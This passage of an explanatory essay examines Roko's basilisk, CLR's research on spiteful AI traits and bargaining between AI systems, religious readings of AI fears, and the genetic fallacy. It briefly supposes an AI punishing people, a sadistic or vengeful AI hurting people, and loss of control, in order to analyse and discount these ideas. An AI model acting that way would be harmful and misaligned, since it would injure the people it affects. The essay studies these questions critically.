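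CLR now has two main research agendas. One is about how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and a desire to punish arise in AI models, and how to prevent them. The other is about "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

For example, suppose two AI systems are ready to fight over something worth 100 units, and that a fight would destroy 40 and leave each with 30. They could agree beforehand to simulate the fight and divide the undamaged prize in the same proportions. Each would get 50, and neither would have to soften its demands. It would be difficult to get both sides to trust the simulation and keep the agreement. CLR is also concerned that early decisions in AI development could rule out such arrangements.

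Unlike in Roko's argument, the agents in this research generally exist at the same time and can send each other demands, so a threat doesn't have to influence anyone before the AI making it exists. The researchers look for ways to prevent threats or make them less destructive, whereas someone who accepts Roko's argument gives in. They also don't predict that an AI will punish people for having read about it. A sadistic or vengeful AI might hurt people, but it wouldn't need Roko's reasoning to do so.

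Roko's argument uses an idea similar to one in CLR's *Priority areas*, a page from 2020. The page lists work on "correlated decision making", in which agents take into account that others who reason as they do will choose as they do. However, CLR's example is about cooperation, not blackmail, and CLR now calls the page outdated but considers several of the areas still relevant.

### Religion and the argument from origins

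Some critics use the basilisk to argue that fear of AI is really a religion. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025), a blog post about the investor Peter Thiel's talk of doomsday, calls it the "Pascal's Wager of Singularitarianism". Singularitarians are people who expect a "singularity", the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition.

In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments and calls the expectation of a superintelligent being an example of "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in something outwardly secular. In a comment quoted on the blog Last Word on Nothing, Singler said it was interesting that an "explicitly secular community" had adopted religious categories.

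The basilisk's resemblance to religion is hard to dispute, since it involves a nearly all-powerful being that judges people by whether they served it and punishes those who knew of it and fell short. Mainstream warnings about AI also have religious echoes, such as a possible end of the world and a small group who saw it coming. But that doesn't show the warnings are wrong, since nuclear war would also resemble the apocalypse in the Book of Revelation and is still a real danger.

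Other critics treat the idea as a symptom of how its believers think. *Slate*'s 2014 article quoted a friend of its writer who thought belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". This is a poor explanation because it doesn't identify a mistake in the argument, and most LessWrong readers who answered the 2016 survey didn't accept the argument.

The general reply is that where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Philosophers call the opposite assumption the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because of their experiments. Similarly, whether training gives AI systems the intended goals is a question for experiments, even if the people who first asked it had strange ideas about other things.

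Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that many readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or disproved. A date alone doesn't make a prediction scientific, since religious groups have set dates for the end of the world. Carlsmith also gave probabilities for separate premises and invited readers to disagree with each one. Researchers can test some of these premises long before 2070, but they have no comparable way to test whether a future AI will punish people for what they are doing now.

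An idea's origin can still be good evidence about how much to trust the people who hold it. Suppose 100 people say they fear loss of control, but all of them learned about it on the same forum. Their agreement counts for much less than that of 100 people who reached the same conclusion separately. If *n* opinions all correlate with one another at *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

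independent ones. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is only about two. Turing, Good and Wiener can't have got the idea from LessWrong, so their concern is more independent of the forum than that of its members.

A community's history may also show what it overlooks. People who came to AI through decision theory may find it natural to imagine a single agent with a clear goal, and think less about companies, laws or inequality. Similarly, Yudkowsky's angry reaction to Roko's post is some evidence about his judgement when an idea alarms him. It is a reason to be more careful about accepting MIRI's 90% figure on his authority, but not to think that training works better than he says.
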